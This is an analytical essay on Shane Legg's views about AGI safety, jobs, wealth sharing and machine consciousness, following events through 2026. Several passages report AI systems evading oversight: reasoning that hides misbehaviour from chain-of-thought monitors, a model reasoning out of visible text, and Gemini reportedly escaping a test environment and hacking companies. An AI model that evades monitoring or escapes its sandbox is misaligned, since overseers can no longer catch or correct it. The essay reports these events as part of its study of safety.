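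The evidence since then has mostly been discouraging. Three months before the joint paper, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had already reported the finding in its title. Brodsky's *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026) describes later research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

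Korbak and colleagues had also warned about new designs that let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra would use one, called recurrent depth. A model with recurrent depth runs its internal layers repeatedly before it produces the next piece of text, so it can take more reasoning steps without writing them down. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers thought Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned against a race towards AI that nobody can monitor. In the 2025 paper, he, Korbak and their colleagues had asked developers to weigh the loss of readable reasoning before adopting such a design.

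The broadest evidence came on 2 December 2026 from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI. Many were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Developers have at least begun to report on the problem. In a talk called *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak welcomed the fact that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now discuss monitorability in their system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. Legg's colleagues Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan have continued to argue for keeping reasoning readable in "The case for reasoning transparency", which they wrote for the DeepMind Institute. They describe the chain of thought as a window through which people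 can watch for scheming and deception, and say that "we must strive to keep that window open". Their piece shows that DeepMind's safety researchers no longer take readable reasoning for granted, but it isn't independent support for Legg, since both were among his co-authors in 2025 and he is the institute's managing editor.

Legg's plan therefore looked better supported when he described it to Fry than it did a year later. If the reasoning becomes unreadable, his fallback is interpretability, but Korbak and colleagues thought interpretability would need further breakthroughs before it could provide reliable tools for overseeing AI agents.

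### Tests before release

Besides system two safety, which concerns what an AI chooses to do, Legg describes safeguards against people misusing it. DeepMind tests its models internally for a while before release, using a growing collection of tests. Testers try to trick or force a model into helping with a bioweapon or with hacking. The company assesses how capable the model is in each risky area and applies precautions to match, which can mean not releasing it. In 2023, Patel asked Legg whether developers should commit to safety standards at given levels of capability and pause if they fell short. Legg called the idea sensible but said it was hard to write down anything concrete, and by 2025 he was describing a version of it as normal practice.

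Legg doesn't tell Fry how much risk DeepMind would accept, or who decides. His account also assumes that the danger begins when a model is released, which turned out to be wrong in 2026. *Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) recounts how Google's own Gemini broke out of an outside company's testing environment and hacked several companies. Withholding a model doesn't protect against an accident during the tests meant to show whether it is safe.

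### Extinction and slowing down

Legg used to speak about AI risk in starker terms. In the 2011 email interview he called it his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he wrote "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, as opposed to in the distant future. He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The question was only about badly made AI, so these figures are not his estimate of the overall risk.

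By 2023 he sounded more hopeful. He told TIME there was a 70% chance that by 2028 he and others would have solved the problem of making powerful AI behave as its creators intend. "I have a feeling this is doable," he said. He thought later research had dealt with many of the difficulties that early researchers foresaw, such as getting machines to understand human values, and that many pessimists had not taken this into account.

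That 70% is less reassuring because Legg also gives even odds of AGI by the same year. If the two events were independent, there would be a 15% chance (half of the remaining 30%) of AGI arriving by 2028 with the safety problem unsolved. They are unlikely to be independent. Legg thinks that safety depends on capability, which would lower the figure, but an early AGI would leave less time for safety research, which would raise it. The chance could therefore be anywhere from zero to 30%.

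In April 2025 Legg co-wrote a 145-page DeepMind paper on AGI safety. Nolan (2025) reports in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* that the paper gives risks that "permanently destroy humanity" as clear examples of severe harm, but does not explain how AGI might cause extinction. The paper divides the dangers into deliberate misuse, misaligned systems, mistakes, and structural risks from conflicting incentives between people, companies or countries. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called the paper an admirable effort but said much more was needed. He thought people were far closer to building superhuman AI than to understanding how to control it.

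Eight months later, Legg and Fry discuss superintelligence and safety at length without mentioning extinction. Fry, unlike Legg's interviewer in 2011, doesn't ask about it. Legg was also speaking to a general audience on his employer's podcast. He says he now focuses mainly on what follows if AGI arrives and is "reasonably safe", a premise that excludes the worst outcomes. He may instead have become less worried, though nothing in the April paper suggests this.

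His position on slowing down has shifted too. He spoke to Fry as if competition might make stopping impossible. In September 2026, according to Constantin's article on the DeepMind Institute, he told the Financial Times that AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had just called on the industry to slow the release of its most advanced models, though not to pause. Legg described the proposal as "interesting directionally" and "worth considering". He stopped well short of committing to it, but he treated the pace of development as something companies can choose.

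Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents with misbehaving models. She also points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Without such methods, nobody can say with much confidence whether capabilities have outpaced safety, so a company that doesn't want to slow down can always claim they haven't.

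## The 2025 episode: work, wealth and machine consciousness

Legg tells Fry that he now focuses mostly on what happens if AGI arrives and is reasonably safe for its level of capability. "What about everything else?" he asks, and says the list is enormous. From that list, Fry presses him hardest on how people will live if nobody needs their work.

### Wages when machine thinking is cheap

Legg says in the episode that people currently contribute mental and physical labour and get access to the economy's resources in return. If machines do the mental part cheaply, that arrangement "may not work the same anymore". He expects total output to grow a great deal, so there would be no shortage of goods and services. The problem would be how to share them with people who can no longer earn much from their labour.

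This could happen without every job disappearing. Wages can fall a long way because employers have little reason to pay a person much more for a task than a machine would cost. Growth doesn't automatically make up the loss. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60 of them. If AI doubles output but cuts the workers' share to 20%, they receive 40 units out of 200, a third less than before. At that share, output would have to triple for them to receive 60 units again.

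Legg compares AGI with the Industrial Revolution, when people harnessed energy to do mechanical work and became much richer. He thinks AGI could bring "a real golden age". The comparison is better evidence about wealth than about jobs, because when machines took over heavy labour, people could move into mental work, and AGI by Legg's definition can do that work too.

Legg offers no scheme for sharing the wealth, and says only that the question needs far more thought. Ho's *Controlling the capital after AGI* sorts the main proposals for universal redistribution. One basic choice is whether to tax the owners of the machines and pay everyone an income, or to give everyone a share in the machines. Legg, whose employer would presumably help pay for either, doesn't say which he would prefer.

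### Legg's predictions for the next few years

Legg doesn't expect great economic disruption in the next few years. He thinks AI will go from being a useful tool to doing a good deal of valuable work, faster in some fields than in others. His example is software, where a job that once took 100 engineers might take 20 with advanced AI tools. Fry points out that this leaves 80 engineers with nothing to do, and that graduates are already noticing the effects. Losing four in five jobs would be a great disruption for software engineers, so Legg's prediction can only apply to the economy as a whole.

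Even then, it is hard to reconcile with his guess that minimal AGI is about two years away. A system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do should be able to do a lot of office work. Both predictions could be right if employers are slow to adopt such systems, or if the first ones are expensive to run, but Legg doesn't explicitly say this.

As a rule of thumb, Legg says that if you can do all your work over the internet with an ordinary laptop, he thinks advanced AI will be able to do at least some of it. This covers some of the best-paid people in the economy, including specialists in finance or machine learning and lawyers who handle complicated mergers. Plumbers are safer, because robots aren't yet good enough and will take even longer to become cheaper than a human plumber. Legg also thinks some laptop work will keep its value because a particular person does it. For example,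 an influencer's followers may care that a real person is behind the videos.

Plumbers are only relatively protected, because office workers who lose their jobs may retrain as plumbers, and those who don't will have less to spend on plumbing. When Fry remarks that Legg's exceptions leave a lot of people out, he replies that more experts should study the problem.

Cutting a team from 100 engineers to 20 without losing output requires each remaining engineer to produce five times as much. AI that writes code faster may not be enough, because writing code is only part of producing software. If engineers spend half their time writing code and AI cuts that time to zero, each could finish only twice as much, and the work of 100 would still take 50. For 20 to be enough, AI would also have to take over more than half of the remaining work, such as planning and testing.

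The number of jobs also depends on how much software people want. If lower costs led customers to want five times as much software, all 100 engineers would still be busy, even if each produced five times as much as before.

Even if the number of engineers fell, as Legg forecast, AI might not be doing their work. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago who now works at Google DeepMind, said in mid-2026 that he had seen no evidence of AI destroying white-collar jobs on a large scale. But *Google DeepMind Economist Warns of an AI ‘Cascade Effect’ on Jobs* (2026) also quotes his worry that firms might lay people off just to avoid looking slow to adopt AI, and end up worse off.

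### Whether experts are behind the public

Legg has taken his concerns to the vice-chancellors of the Russell Group, an association of leading British research universities. He told them that AGI would arrive within ten years and would start to do a significant fraction of all cognitive work. He asked that every department, from law and medicine to mathematics, consider what this meant for its own subject, since each studies something that depends on human intelligence. He thinks far too few people are doing so.

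Fry asks whether he feels like the experts of March 2020, who were warning of a pandemic while everyone else was still in the pub. Legg says it does feel a bit like that. He concedes that most predictions of enormous change come to nothing, so ignoring them is usually a sensible rule, but thinks people should make an exception when they understand what is driving the change. The comparison flatters the forecasters of AGI, however. Epidemiologists in March 2020 could count cases and calculate how quickly they were doubling, whereas researchers have no agreed measure of how far away AGI is. (Fry closes the episode by saying that we are "right on the bend of the curve", but an exponential curve has no bend. It grows by the same proportion in every interval, and the apparent corner moves when someone changes the scale of the graph.)

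In 2020 the experts were also ahead of the public, but Legg thinks the public is often ahead on AI. People outside technology ask him whether AI already has human intelligence, since it speaks more languages than they do and can explain their tax returns. Specialists are more likely to tell him it is an amusing tool. He thinks many of them judge it by something they tried a year ago, and like to believe their own subject is too deep for a machine.

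Legg bases this on his own conversations, not a survey, and the people who talk to a founder of DeepMind about AI are not a random sample. In 2009, he admitted a similar selection bias in the few people he had asked about AGI dates. He may be right about some specialists' motives, but a lawyer might also be unimpressed because they can spot mistakes in a contract that a layman would miss.

The members of the public Legg describes are also wrong by his own standard, because they think AI already has human intelligence and he spends half the episode explaining why it doesn't. He presumably means that they have a better sense of where AI is going. Researchers could test that by asking specialists and laypeople to predict which tasks in a field next year's models will manage, then checking the predictions a year later.

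### Consciousness

Legg doesn't think current AI systems are conscious. A group at DeepMind has been looking at whether future ones might be and has consulted leading experts. His short summary is that "nobody really knows".

Legg asks the experts whether a hypothetical "Gemini 10", a distant successor to Google's present models, would be conscious in the body of a humanoid robot. It would learn, combine information from its senses, remember its own history in the world and talk about its own consciousness. The experts tell him "probably not" or "probably yes" and then admit that they aren't sure.

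The thought experiment is useful because it removes several common reasons to doubt that an AI is conscious. A chatbot has no body, keeps little memory of its past and stops learning once its training ends. Gemini 10 has none of these limitations, and the experts still can't settle whether it is conscious. They must therefore be unsure about something more basic, such as whether the right kind of information processing is enough for experience or whether experience requires a living body. Asking the robot wouldn't settle the question either. As Legg points out, people can already prompt models to talk about their own consciousness, and those models learned to talk from human writing.

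Legg says it is hard even to make the question scientific, because nobody knows how to frame consciousness as something measurable. This difficulty also affects his opinion of current systems, which lack many of the features he attributes to Gemini 10. Their absence counts against current systems being conscious only if those features matter to consciousness, and experts disagree about that too.

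Legg is sure only that some people will believe such machines are conscious and others won't. They could then disagree about whether an owner may erase a robot's memory, for example. They could also disagree about his hope that machines will relieve people of tedious labour, since anyone who thinks the machines are conscious will want to know what the labour is like for them. Legg asks how society will handle the disagreement but doesn't suggest an answer.

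### The search for an economist and the DeepMind Institute

DeepMind had started recruiting people to work on these questions. 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist* describes a job studying the influence of AGI on economics, law, health, education and machine consciousness. In January 2026, the month after Legg's conversation with Fry came out, the company was looking for a Chief AGI Economist in London. According to Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026), the company called the economy one of the "most critical and least understood" questions about a world after AGI. A Google DeepMind notice for a Director of AGI Economics lists the future of scarcity and the distribution of power and resources as subjects to study. Imas got that job and announced it on 8 May, according to Blockchain.News' *Google DeepMind Hires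 AGI Economics Director* (2026).

The DeepMind Institute followed on 16 September. Legg runs it with Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) reports that the institute publishes essays by researchers inside and outside Google, and aims to make academic work on AGI accessible to the public. In their opening essay, the directors say that society needs broad debate to reach a consensus on how to respond to AGI, and that the contributors "will not always agree".

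On its website, the DeepMind Institute describes its essays as conversation starters that "should not be read as Google's official view". Authors can therefore disagree with the company, but Google is not committed to anything they recommend, such as a new tax. Google staff wrote at least four of the five pieces on the site at its launch, so the institute began much narrower than the effort across every university department that Legg had asked for.

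One of those pieces, *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), takes up the question of distribution that he had left open with Fry. It evaluates eleven policies for managing economic disruption from AI by how well each would protect people's welfare, whether it would preserve their agency and democratic power, how feasible it is, and whether it would still work if the economy developed in ways its designers didn't expect. Preserving people's power matters because a generous payment could keep them comfortable while leaving them no say in how the economy works. Jacobs and Imas find some of the policies more feasible than others, and are optimistic that society has the tools to shape what happens.

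A Google DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, compares 24 measures and makes a firmer recommendation, which is to start with a negative income tax and back it up with targeted industrial policy. Under a negative income tax, the government pays people whose earnings fall below a certain level. The payment is G − t × earnings, where G is a guaranteed minimum and t is the rate at which the payment shrinks as earnings rise. If G were £12,000 and t were 50%, somebody with no earnings would receive £12,000, somebody earning £10,000 would receive £7,000, and payments would stop once earnings reached £24,000.

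The paper calls its strategy "least regret", and the formula helps explain why. In a town of 100 people who each earn £30,000, the negative income tax pays nothing. If 20 of them lose all their earnings, it pays £240,000 a year without anyone having to predict the losses or pass a new law. If all 100 do, the bill is £1.2 million and there are no wages left to tax, so the money has to come from profits or from the owners of capital. The scheme therefore handles moderate disruption well, but the extreme case raises the same question of who owns the machines. The ranking of the 24 measures is also only as reliable as the automated multi-agent system that produced it, since nobody has data from an economy with AGI.

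Legg returned to the subject of the economy on 29 October. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) try to explain why AI has improved so quickly while the economy has barely changed. Part of their answer, as Imas summarises it, is that people have been looking at AI agents one at a time, while economic change depends on how organisations use them and compete. They distinguish competence, an agent's skill at tasks such as coding, from coordination, how well agents work together. They think the visible transformation may come from better coordination, which most tests of AI don't yet measure.

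The economist Ronald Coase argued that a firm grows until organising one more activity internally costs as much as buying it on the market. If AI agents could coordinate cheaply enough, that limit might disappear, and firms could become far larger than any today. A few owners might then collect much of the new wealth, which would make the distribution problem Legg raises harder to solve.

Imas and colleagues also expect AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure. If they are right, the first sign of trouble for Legg's 100 software engineers would be lower pay, which would not show up in a count of how many still had jobs.

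The essay also uses Legg's terms differently. With Fry, he had contrasted his definition of AGI with those based on how it would transform society. According to Imas, the three of them define thresholds, including minimal AGI, by how they transform the economy. They also reserve the term superintelligence for AI that is both extremely competent and extremely good at coordination. Less than a year earlier, Legg had said that every definition of superintelligence he had come up with had significant problems.
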